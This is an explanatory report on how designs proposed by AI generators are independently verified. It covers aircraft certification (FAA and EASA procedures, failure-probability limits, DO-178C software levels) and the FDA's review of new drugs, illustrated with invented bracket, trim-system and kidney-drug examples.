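# Independent verification of AI-generated designs in safety-critical engineering

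## What is independent verification of a design, and what does AI change?

Independent verification of a design means that people who did not produce the design check it and the evidence that it is safe. Aviation authorities require this before an aircraft may carry passengers, and medicines regulators before a company may sell a drug. Engineers and chemists now use AI systems, called generators, to propose designs such as the geometry of a part, a program or a molecule. If a generator's users collect years of evidence that its predictions are correct, they may ask why outsiders should still examine each new design.

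In an invented example, an engineer needs a metal bracket to fix a passenger seat to the cabin floor. The bracket must carry 20 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of two tonnes, without breaking. The engineer enters the bolt positions, the space that has to stay clear, the metal and the load, and the generator returns a shape. Engineers already make parts this way.

Verification is checking that a design meets its stated requirements. For the bracket, an engineer calculates the stresses, or pulls a specimen until it breaks, and compares the result with 20 kN. Validation is checking that the requirements, or a model used in the analysis, fit the real world and the intended use. For the bracket, this includes checking whether 20 kN is the right figure for a hard landing and whether the computer model represents the metal as the factory makes it. A bracket that holds 20 kN in the laboratory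 can still break in a crash if the floor twists and the load comes from the side. NASA's *SWE-141*, the part of the agency's software handbook on independent checking, makes the same distinction between verification, which concerns conformity to the specification, and validation, which concerns whether the product solves the right problem.

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a design meets the rules. For aircraft in the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In an independent review, people who did not produce the design and do not answer to those who did examine the design and its evidence. A manufacturer can verify and validate the bracket entirely with its own staff, but an independent review requires someone else to examine it. The review behind a certificate can be thorough or brief.

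### Technical, managerial and financial independence

An annex to IEEE 1012, the engineering association's standard on verification and validation, divides verifiers' independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds (IEEE, 2005). That edition dealt with software, but the current one also covers systems and hardware (IEEE, 2025), and the division fits hardware such as a bracket well enough.

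Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. It guards against mistakes that people close to the work no longer notice. An analyst who helped to set up the generator may have assumed that the load on the seat comes from straight ahead, and will probably assume it again when checking. Sharing tools is also a risk, because a fault in a simulation program gives the manufacturer and the reviewer the same wrong answer. IEEE permits shared tools where a separate version would cost too much, provided the reviewers test them. For off-the-shelf tools, it accepts an extensive history of use in place of that test and tells the reviewers to concentrate on the input data.

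Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a separate organisation, decide which parts to examine and how, and send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without the developers' prior approval. Otherwise, a manufacturer could steer them towards the strong parts of the design or soften their findings. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so the developers of a troubled project cannot cut the review's funding when there are the most problems to find.

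Actual arrangements mix the three. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 study of the Space Shuttle's software, gives the US Navy's Trident submarine programme as an example of the full form, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it. At the other end, a checking team inside the developer's own organisation attends the developers' meetings and reports to the same managers. The National Academies committee warned that such a team may unconsciously approve the group's bad decisions. IEEE and the committee assess the arrangement differently when one lead contractor hires both the developers and the checkers. IEEE counts financial independence as intact because the checkers have a separate budget, while the committee stressed that direction and funding come from the same source.

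The Air Force told the committee that the further removed the checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. It also reported that the mere presence of a capable outside team gave developers a strong incentive to work carefully, a benefit that a count of discovered errors would not show. NASA accepts the delay for the software of its largest projects, including human space flight, where it funds and manages the outside checking separately from the project.

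### What a prediction record might replace

A prediction record is a file of predictions about designs, each set beside the result that somebody later measured. For three earlier brackets from the same generator it might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Bracket | Predicted failure load | Measured failure load | Error (predicted minus measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.0 kN | 25.0 kN | −1.0 kN (−4.0% of measured) |
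| B | 26.5 kN | 26.0 kN | +0.5 kN (+1.9%) |
| C | 21.0 kN | 19.5 kN | +1.5 kN (+7.7%) |

The errors average only about 4.5% in absolute value, but bracket C was predicted to hold the required 20 kN and broke below it. Positive errors are the dangerous kind because they overstate a bracket's strength, and an error of a given size is more dangerous when the prediction is close to the requirement.

Now the generator produces bracket D, with a predicted failure load of 23 kN. The record could replace any of three things.

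- *A test of the new design.* The manufacturer does not pull bracket D to destruction. It submits the prediction, with the record as the reason to believe it. The authority still examines the drawings, the analysis and the record, and still decides.
- *The depth of the outside look.* The authority's engineers read a summary where they would once have repeated the stress calculation, or they open one bracket file in ten. They keep the decision, but they know less when they make it.
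- *The outside decision itself.* Nobody outside the manufacturer rules on bracket D. A good record and a predicted load above 20 kN are enough to put it on the aircraft.

An argument for one of these may not support the others. To drop the test, the manufacturer needs grounds for thinking that the prediction is accurate for bracket D, and measured failure loads are roughly the right type of evidence. A shallower review needs more than that, because reviewers also look for things that the record does not contain, such as a load case that the engineer forgot or a bolt that a mechanic cannot reach. Bracket A's failure load does not help them find either. Giving up the outside decision also raises the question of who keeps the record. If the manufacturer chooses which brackets to break, pays for the tests and writes up the results, the record has no managerial or financial independence, even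 if every row is accurate.

IEEE already accepts past performance as evidence in one case, when a project takes software from elsewhere without the usual documents. A review still takes place, but reviewers may study how the software behaved in similar systems. IEEE lists advantages, including real data and an established list of past discrepancies, but adds that differences in the new system could cause errors that never appeared in the old one. Reviewers must also reassess how serious a failure would be in the new use.

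### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

The most visible change is the number of designs to verify. Ryan McClelland, a research engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses commercial AI software to design structural mounts for scientific instruments. NASA (2024) reports that for one of them, a bracket for the balloon-borne telescope EXCITE, two human experts worked on their designs over two days, while both AI designs took about an hour. Testing a specimen to failure still takes as long as before, so more designs wait for testing and review.

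Many of the extra candidates will be bad. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, frontier models of spring 2026, on 50 engineering briefs. It graded the resulting parts and assemblies by geometric checks and by finite element analysis, which divides a shape into small pieces and calculates how each responds to load. None of 400 first attempts met every requirement of its brief. After one round of feedback from the analysis, one of 400 revised attempts did. In the longest run, which averaged 68 minutes per brief, 9 of the 50 designs passed. Repeated checking improves the output, but the grading used simulation and no physical specimens. The nine passes are therefore still predictions, and they could enter a prediction record only after somebody had built and broken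 the parts.

The shapes are also unfamiliar, and in a NASA feature on the mounts McClelland called them "somewhat alien and weird". He argued that they lower risk, because stress analyses showed stress factors almost ten times lower than in parts designed by a human expert. But he was describing his own process, and the figure comes from calculation. In the same interview he said that the algorithm can make structures too thin on its own, so a person needs to check its work. An inspector who has seen many ordinary brackets knows where they crack, but it is doubtful how much of that knowledge applies to a part that resembles a bone. This difficulty predates generative AI, since conventional optimisation programs, which remove material where it carries little load, already produced counterintuitive structures.

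An AI-generated design also has no designer who can explain each choice. Conventional assurance in aviation assumes there is one, as the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) points out, and that assumption does not extend readily to AI. The FAA was writing about systems that learn their task and then perform it in flight. A bracket is easier to verify, because anyone can measure it, cut it open and load it until it fails, but a reviewer still has nobody to ask why one rib is thinner than its neighbour. *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026), a trial of a generative design tool on the chassis of a small satellite, lists this black-box character among the tool's clear limitations, along with results that were not ready for manufacture. Son and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which their agents can first write a blueprint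 of the load paths, interfaces and dimensions that the design is supposed to respect. A reviewer can check the part against the blueprint, but the blueprint needs checking too, because the generator also produced it.

Generators also change often. A generator version is one fixed configuration of model, prompts, tools and settings, and a change to any of them makes a new version. The definition covers more than the model because a change to the tools alone can affect the designs. When Son and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-5.5, a tool that renders a part from 21 viewpoints, the average share of requirements met rose from 19.4% to 29.3%. Another change could lower it. Brackets A, B and C are evidence about the version that produced them, so if the supplier updates the software, the manufacturer has to show that they are still relevant evidence about the new version.

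AI can also reduce the number of people inside the manufacturer who review a design. A bracket used to pass between a designer, a stress analyst and a machinist, each of whom could object. In Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware*, McClelland described his process as replacing that exchange with one "all done by the computer". This saves months but also removes some informal second opinions. *MechFoundry* (2026) goes further, with a research system in which AI agents propose an object's supports, loads and materials, and another AI agent responds at every approval gate in place of the user. In such a system, a wrong load at the start can pass through every later step because the analysis checks the object against that same load.

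The seat must withstand the same crash loads regardless of who or what designed the bracket. More generally, Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that AI changes who or what produces engineering work but not the need for evidence. He also cautions that a written requirement can leave out part of what engineers intend. "Breaks above 20 kN" is a checkable version of "keeps the passenger's seat in place", but even a perfect check of the first can miss part of the second.

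About 60 specialists reached a similar view at a NASA astrophysics workshop on emerging technologies for space missions in March 2025. *Workshop Summary Report* (Crill and Siegler, 2025) identifies the validation of AI outputs, which it takes to include verification and test, as the central challenge of generative design. It describes the validation requirements as "no different from those applied to conventional, non-AI designs". The workshop's opinion is not binding, but it is notable because the participants had high hopes for AI and still did not ask for looser requirements. They did suggest a fast track for early demonstrations, on commercial flights or on Class D missions, for which NASA accepts more risk.

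Designs that must meet the same requirements can take different amounts of work to verify. The maker of an unusually shaped bracket, for example, may have to produce more evidence than the maker of a familiar one to reach the same standard, because there are no decades of experience with similar brackets to draw on.

### AI as designer and AI inside the product

The finished bracket is a piece of metal that contains no AI, and it behaves the same way whatever software shaped it. The same is true of a drug molecule that a generator proposed. AI that runs inside a product, such as an image-recognition system that helps a pilot land, is different because it acts during the flight, and the authority has to consider how it will respond to situations that nobody tested.

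Most aviation guidance on AI concerns AI inside the product. The FAA says its roadmap is mainly for assuring the safety of AI in aircraft and related systems in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI as a framework for deploying AI in aviation. EASA also sorts applications into levels by the relation between the AI and its human end user, but these levels don't obviously cover a part that AI designed, such as a bracket. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* treats AI-based tools as a separate strand of work in its plan for 2024 to 2027. The FAA roadmap's principle that responsibility stays with the system's designer and the AI's developer, and cannot rest with the AI, also applies to AI that generates designs.

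The passage closest to the bracket case is a short one in EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA discusses when an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification, a formal process that establishes how far engineers may rely on the tool. A tool may need none if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under this approach, a manufacturer could use almost any generator to design the seat bracket, provided that independent checkers verified every bracket in full. A manufacturer that offered its prediction record instead would have to have the generator itself qualified.

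## How is an aircraft design reviewed before it may fly?

The seat bracket from the earlier example would normally reach the authority as one drawing among the thousands that define an airliner. The authority approves the whole design by issuing a type certificate, which every aircraft built to that design relies on. In the United States, Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations sets the procedure for obtaining the certificate, and Part 25 sets the technical standards for transport-category aeroplanes, which include airliners. EASA uses a European Part 21 and a parallel technical code, CS-25. Sovero (2026), in *Aircraft Certification*, counts up to eight phases in the American process. The section headings in *Type Certificates* (2026), from the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), follow roughly the same order, from application through tests to the manufacturer's duties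 after approval.

### Application and certification basis

Anyone may apply, and according to the copy of the rules in CustomsMobile's *Aeronautics and Space* (2025), an application for an aircraft needs only a three-view drawing and whatever preliminary data exist. The authority therefore becomes involved while the manufacturer can still change most of the design.

The authority then settles the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet. It starts from the rules in force on the date of the application, and an application for a transport aeroplane lasts five years. A manufacturer that needs longer can ask for an extension, but the design must then meet the rules in force on a later date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the manufacturer chooses that date, which can be no more than five years before the certificate is issued. An airliner certified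 in 2031 after such an extension would have to meet rules in force in 2026 or later.

Some designs do not fit the rules as written. If the rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, the authority writes special conditions for it. The authority can also grant an exemption from a rule, or make an equivalent-level-of-safety finding if other features compensate for a rule the design does not literally meet.

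Embraer's automatic take-off system for the E195-E2 jet shows why special conditions are necessary. The system raises the nose and controls the initial climb. The existing rules were written for pilots doing this and allow for differences in their technique, whereas an automatic system varies with the accuracy of its sensors. AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* reports that the FAA proposed that the system may not lengthen the take-off distance by more than 1% with both engines running. Embraer would also have to demonstrate safe handling when the aircraft is out of trim. Embraer applied in December 2021, and the FAA published the proposed conditions in October 2026.

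A strangely shaped bracket would probably not need special conditions, because the strength requirements apply to any shape, but a new material or manufacturing process might need them.

### The FAA's 2026 proposal

On 26 June 2026, the FAA published a proposal to amend the certification standards, "Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization". It would add frequently granted exemptions and special conditions to the regulations so that applicants and officials don't have to negotiate them again for each aircraft. In its summary, the FAA calls the rule "both deregulatory and relieving" and expects it to make certification faster and less expensive while maintaining or increasing safety.

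According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, the proposed changes cover emergency exit marking, cabin layouts, lavatory fire protection, oxygen outlets and operation without normal electrical power. Propeller aeroplanes would need a way to stop the crew moving a power lever below flight idle in the air, unless certified for it. NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), a notice from a trade association for aviation businesses, highlights new provisions for low-occupancy and non-commercial aeroplanes, which would affect interior doors and access to aisles and exits. Several changes would also bring the American text closer to CS-25. Shepardson's *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* (2026) reports the FAA's argument that consistent requirements would benefit manufacturers.

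The proposal is not yet law. At commenters' request, the FAA extended the comment deadline from 25 August to 24 September (FAA, *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, 2026). *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 1 October that the comment period had closed and that the FAA had announced no date for a final rule. The day before, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had called for faster approvals, warning that the United States could fall behind China. Ryan reports the remarks alongside the example of the Boeing 737 MAX 7, whose certification took more than eight years.

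The proposal turns decisions that officials have reached many times into general rules, but officials examined each of those cases before they saw the pattern. The changes concern what a design must achieve, and the FAA's summary does not include any transfer of the decision on compliance to someone else.

### Showing and finding compliance

For every requirement in the certification basis, the applicant and the authority agree on a means of compliance, the kind of evidence that will be accepted to show that the design meets the requirement. EASA's guidance lists ten, including calculation, safety assessment, laboratory test, flight test, inspection and simulation. For the bracket, the manufacturer might propose a stress calculation supported by a test to failure.

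Authorities sometimes accept a method in advance for a whole industry. In November 2026, the FAA accepted an updated specification from ASTM, a standards body, as a means of compliance with 65 sections of Part 23, the rules for small aeroplanes. Its use is voluntary, and manufacturers may still propose other methods for the FAA to accept, as AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* notes. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on a prediction record would have to propose it at this stage and persuade the authority to accept it before using it, because results from a method the authority has not accepted may not count as proof of compliance.

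Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with applicable requirements* (2024) then requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has done so, and certify in a statement that it has complied. The federal statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, requires a similar certification for design data that the applicant submits "for a finding of compliance".

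An FAA engineer or a delegate makes the finding separately, by reading the report, deciding whether the evidence satisfies the rule, and signing. The engineer can reject the analysis, ask for another test or insist on watching it. Before a test, an inspector normally checks the test article against its drawing, because testing a bracket two millimetres thicker than the drawing gives little evidence about the bracket that will fly. The FAA could not repeat every calculation for a whole airliner, so it chooses what to examine closely and depends on the applicant to reveal what matters. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed to require transport-aeroplane applicants to submit certain safety-critical information and to keep disclosing it afterwards.

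### Who makes the findings

The FAA does not have enough engineers to make every finding itself, but federal law allows it to delegate some of the work to private individuals and companies. A designated engineering representative is an individual engineer whom the FAA appoints for a specialty such as structures. Some are consultants, and others work for the manufacturer whose data they approve. A company with Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) has an internal unit whose members make findings for the FAA within agreed limits and under FAA supervision.

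In Europe, a company that designs airliners must normally hold a design organisation approval. Its independent checkers, usually called compliance verification engineers, must examine the evidence that a design meets the requirements before the company sends it to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's guidance requires that the person who verifies a compliance document did not create its data, but it allows the two to work together. EASA then decides which evidence to investigate itself and relies on the company's declaration of compliance for the rest.

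| Who checks | Who pays them | What the signature means |
|---|---|---|
| FAA engineer | The FAA | The FAA finds that the design complies |
| Designated engineering representative | The manufacturer, as employer or client | A finding on the FAA's behalf, within the appointment |
| ODA unit member | The company that holds the ODA | A finding on the FAA's behalf, within the company's authorisation |
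| Compliance verification engineer in Europe | The approved design organisation | The company's own showing is complete and correct, and EASA may still examine it |

Only the first row has all of the technical, managerial and financial independence that IEEE describes. An ODA unit member can be technically independent of a bracket's designer but still be paid by the company that wants it approved. A US law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, tries to provide some of the missing managerial independence. It requires the FAA to approve newly selected unit members individually and makes it unlawful for supervisors at a manufacturer of transport aeroplanes to interfere with unit members' findings, but it does not change who pays the members.

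In aviation, "outside review" already includes a good deal of checking by the manufacturer's own staff. A manufacturer that asked for a lighter review of designs from its AI generator would therefore have to say whether the change applied to the FAA's engineers, its own ODA unit or both.

### Severity classes and allowed probabilities

For a bracket, the applicant mostly has to show that it is strong enough. For systems such as flight controls, electrical power and brakes, the applicant also has to show what happens when something fails. The main requirement is section 25.1309, which the FAA rewrote in 2024, largely in line with CS-25. The FAA explains how to comply in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B.

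Engineers first identify each failure condition, a state of the aircraft that one or more failures can cause, and classify it by the severity of its effect. Conditions with worse effects must be rarer. The table lists the classes, their limits, and the software levels and objectives that the next part explains.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
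|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C | 62 | 5 |
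| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), for reference only | D | 26 | 2 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough argument that the circular repeats. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes occurred about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each a limit of one per billion hours. The hundred was a convenient guess, so the limit is better understood as an order of magnitude than as a measured boundary.

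The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be. A manufacturer cannot argue that one valve is so reliable that it needs no backup. This limits reliance on predictions, even when past ones have been accurate. It protects against errors in the reliability figures, which engineers often derive from limited data, and against types of failure that nobody anticipated.

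Hidden failures are treated separately because if a backup fails unnoticed, the aircraft may fly for months with no protection left. The 2024 text requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, or otherwise to shorten the time they stay hidden. It adds tighter limits where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight.

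One billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers cannot measure a failure rate this low directly in any test programme, so they calculate it from the measured failure rates of components and how the system combines those components.

### Why regulators judge software by its process

That calculation works for a motor or a relay because there are records of many similar parts wearing out or breaking. Software fails because it contains an error, not because it wears out, and it will fail again whenever the triggering inputs occur. Hours of operation without trouble are little evidence of how it will handle an input that has not yet arisen, and aviation authorities accept no method for assigning a probability to such an error in a safety assessment.

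Regulators assess aircraft software by examining how it was developed. The standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 and which both the FAA and EASA recognise. It assigns software a level based on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must satisfy. An objective is a required result, such as source code that complies with the detailed requirements. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes the core of the approach as traceability, which means that developers link the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one.

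The levels also differ in how thoroughly the code must be tested. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the code runs the trim motor when "the pilot presses the switch" and "the speed is below the limit", one pair of tests must show that changing only the switch condition changes whether the motor runs, and another pair must show the same for the speed condition. Level C requires only that the tests run every statement, and level D does not require that.

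Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but the number that need independence rises from 18 to 30. For the most critical software, the standard therefore mainly adds independent checks of the same work. At levels C and D, the only objectives that need independence belong to quality assurance, whose staff check that the developers followed their plans and have the authority to make them correct problems.

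For a single verification objective, independence means only that someone other than an item's author checks it. To verify that source code complies with the detailed requirements, for example, one engineer writes the code and another compares it with the requirements. Likewise, the person who writes tests from the detailed requirements must not be the one who wrote the code from them. The two people may share an office and a manager, and in some cases a tool may replace the second person. This is only part of what IEEE calls technical independence. Even at level A, 41 objectives do not require independence, so an item's author may check it for those.

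Meeting the standard does not prove that the software's failure rate is as low as one in a billion, and the standard warns against treating its levels as failure rates. A developer can also satisfy every objective when the requirement itself is wrong, as with a wrong load for the bracket.

### Automatic trim, from hazard to accepted evidence

An airliner's automatic trim shows how these parts work together. On most large airliners, the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, tilts to balance the forces that pitch the nose up or down. A motor tilts it by turning a long screw, and with automatic trim a computer controls when the motor runs. The design and figures below are invented.

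Engineers list the ways the function can fail and classify each by how severe its effects would be. If automatic trim stops and a warning appears, the pilots trim by hand, and the condition is minor. If the stabiliser drives the nose down without a command and nobody stops it, the pilots may be unable to hold the nose up, and the condition is catastrophic. A runaway that the pilots stop in time falls between the two. Its class depends on how quickly they recognise it. The manufacturer has to assume a recognition time and then validate it, for example with airline pilots in a simulator. An assumption of this kind proved wrong in the 737 MAX accidents.

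In this design, one computer commands the stabiliser's motor. A second computer, the monitor, independently calculates whether the stabiliser should be moving and cuts the motor's power if its result differs from the first computer's. Suppose that each computer fails dangerously once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and that a monitor failure gives no warning. The aircraft tests the monitor before every flight, and each flight lasts ten hours.

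*The calculation.* The chance that the monitor has already failed grows from zero at take-off to 10 × 10⁻⁵ at landing, so it averages 5 × 10⁻⁵. The chance per hour that the command computer fails while the monitor is dead is then

10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is half the limit for a catastrophic condition. If mechanics tested the monitor only every 100 flight hours instead, the average would be ten times higher and the result would be 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit. The hardware is identical in the two cases. The maintenance schedule is therefore part of the safety case, and an airline that stretched the interval would invalidate the calculation.

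Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Reviewers therefore look for anything that could make both computers fail, such as a shared sensor, a shared power supply, wires in the same bundle or the same misunderstood requirement. If one faulty sensor could make the command computer run the motor and also make the monitor accept the movement as correct, the design breaks the single-failure rule, however rarely the sensor fails.

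An error in the trim software could contribute to a catastrophic condition, so the software starts at level A. Industry guidelines allow a lower level for one or both computers if the manufacturer can show that they are sufficiently independent. For example, the monitor may have to cut power within half a second of an unordered movement. The developers turn this into software requirements, then into code and tests, and record the link at every step. A reviewer can then trace the half-second limit to the code that meets it, or start from any line of code and find out why it is there.

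On a ground rig with the real motor and screw, engineers inject faults and measure how long the monitor takes to respond. In flight, pilots check that the aircraft remains controllable when it is out of trim. Part 25 requires the mistrim in this test to be at least as large as the trim system produces in three seconds of movement at its normal rate.

The manufacturer submits the hazard assessment, the calculation, the search for shared causes, the software records and the test reports. A delegate may make some of the findings. But for features whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the 2020 Act requires the FAA to review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour itself before it delegates the finding or the review of the safety assessment. Routine tasks are exempt from this requirement. In this example, the FAA must check the assumption about the pilots' reaction time.

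If an AI system had designed the trim computer, a record of the AI's past predictions could support the failure rates and perhaps the half-second figure, but it would help little with the hazard classes or the shared causes of failure.

### Flight test, certificate and service

The company's own pilots fly the aircraft first. Once the FAA has examined their results, it authorises official test flights, with its own pilots or delegates on board. Besides the tests for individual rules, Part 21 requires flights to show that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly. The minimum is 300 hours if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft, and 150 hours otherwise. These flights can expose a pump that overheats or a door that jams, but they provide almost no evidence about failures at the low rates that section 25.1309 allows for catastrophic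 conditions.

Before it issues the certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the requirements or compensates for any that it misses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Type Certificates* also requires the FAA to find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. This second finding lets the FAA refuse an aircraft that meets every written rule but is dangerous in a way the rule-writers did not foresee. A changed model of an existing aircraft receives an amended certificate, as the 737 MAX 10 did on 20 October 2026 after thousands of hours of test flights, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026).

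Review continues after an aircraft enters service. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR, 2026) requires a manufacturer to report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. These include any flight-control malfunction that interferes with normal control of the aircraft, which would cover a runaway stabiliser.

For engines, the same regulations use a measured failure rate. Twin-engined airliners on long routes may fly far from any airport, so manufacturers report engine shutdowns across the world fleet, usually every month. For routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, they must issue service information aimed at keeping the rate at or below 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. At that rate, 250,000 engine-hours would produce about five shutdowns, which is enough to notice a problem. In the same number of flight hours,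 the expected number of occurrences of a catastrophic condition at its limit would be 0.00025. The authority can therefore use measured data to monitor engine shutdowns, but has to rely on the analysis for catastrophic conditions.

Service experience can also overturn an earlier finding. In February 2026, the FAA (2026) proposed an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair, for fittings on the horizontal tail of the Airbus A350. Bushings, the metal sleeves inside the fittings, had shifted on aircraft that an earlier European directive did not cover. The authorities had also accepted an Airbus repair as enough to end repeated inspections, but later concluded that it was not. According to the proposal, corrosion and fatigue together could break a fitting and make the aircraft harder to control.

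## How is a new drug reviewed before it may be sold?

Medicines regulators base their decisions mainly on experiments with the drug itself, because nobody can calculate what a new molecule will do in a human body as reliably as an engineer can calculate the stress in a bracket from well-understood physics. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company that develops a drug and pays for its trials is called the sponsor.

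In a hypothetical example, an AI generator proposes a molecule for chronic kidney disease and makes three predictions: the molecule will block a protein that scars the kidney, a daily tablet will put enough of the molecule into the blood, and patients who take it will need dialysis later than other patients. A laboratory can check the effect on the protein in weeks. Checking the level in the blood requires trials in people, and checking the delay to dialysis requires trials that last years.

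| Stage | Question | Who looks from outside the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Which doses are safe enough to try in people? | FDA toxicologists and laboratory inspectors |
| Permission for human trials | Is it reasonable to expose volunteers to the drug? | FDA reviewers and an ethics committee |
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate, and how does the body handle the drug? | The same |
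| Phase 2 | Are there signs of benefit, and at which dose? | The same, sometimes with a data monitoring committee |
| Phase 3 | Does the drug help patients, and what harm does it do? | The same, usually with a data monitoring committee |
| Marketing application | Do the benefits outweigh the risks for the stated use? | An FDA review team, sometimes with an advisory committee |
| Inspections | Are the trial records genuine, and can the factory make the drug consistently? | FDA inspectors |
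| Monitoring after sale | Does the drug cause rare or late harm? | The FDA, doctors and patients |

### Before the first human dose

The sponsor first tests the drug on cells and usually on animals. Toxicologists look for damage to organs and genes, and use the highest dose that did no harm to set a cautious starting dose for people. The main safety studies must follow Good Laboratory Practice, rules on how laboratories plan, record and store their work. Each study has one responsible director and a quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study but inspect it and report to the laboratory's management. The FDA issued the rules in 1978, after its inspectors found careless and even fabricated animal studies. The rules give a reviewer reason to trust that a study was carried out as reported, but not that people will react to the drug as the animals did.

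New drugs do not always have to be tested on animals. On 21 September, the FDA (2026) announced a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its drug regulations, to make clear that tests on human cells and computer models can also count. The rule does not change the standard of evidence. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), it takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless significant objections lead the FDA to withdraw it.

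To start human trials, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application, which contains the laboratory results, manufacturing details and the plan for the first trial. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to stop the trial with a clinical hold. If they don't, it may begin once an ethics committee called an institutional review board has also approved it. The board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. Many boards are commercial companies paid by the sponsor, so they don't have full financial independence in IEEE's sense.

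In June 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a proposed pilot in which academic medical centres or contract research organisations would help sponsors prepare their applications for first human trials (*Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026). These institutions would help both to develop and to review the trial protocols, according to *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. An institution that reviews a protocol it helped to write is not technically independent, so the FDA's power to impose a hold would still matter.

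### The three phases of human trials

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Doctors raise the dose in steps, watch for side effects and measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. For the kidney drug, this tests the prediction about the tablet.

In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug. Researchers compare doses and look for early signs of benefit, such as less protein in the urine. The protein level is a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for the outcome that matters to the patient, which here is the time before dialysis. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and often lasts long enough to count outcomes such as dialysis or death. The trials the sponsor mainly relies on for approval are called pivotal trials.

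FDA staff comment on the plans before the pivotal trials begin. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) advises sponsors to discuss with the agency, by the end of Phase 2, how they will show that a drug works. This discussion resembles the agreement on means of compliance in aviation. The FDA prefers endpoints that directly measure how patients feel, function or survive. For ordinary approval, it accepts a surrogate endpoint only if research has validated it as a predictor of such a benefit. A surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, which the FDA reserves for serious conditions.

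### Keeping the sponsor from judging its own drug

The sponsor designs and pays for the trials and hires the people who run them, so the evidence does not come from a financially independent source. Several safeguards limit the sponsor's influence on the results.

Before anyone sees the results, the sponsor must specify the primary endpoint and how it will analyse the data. Otherwise the sponsor could measure many things and report whichever came out well. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on any one endpoint, its chance of appearing to work on at least one of 20 unrelated endpoints is about 40%. Prespecification is like a blind prediction in that the sponsor commits itself before the result is known.

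In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients receive the drug and which receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Without randomisation, doctors might give a promising drug to their healthier patients, who would have done better anyway. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who received what, so their hopes cannot bias the measurements. Blinding can fail if the drug has an obvious effect. For example, the FDA describes a trial that measures how far patients walk in six minutes, in which patients who guess that they are taking the drug may try harder. Such a failure can disqualify the trial as evidence of effectiveness.

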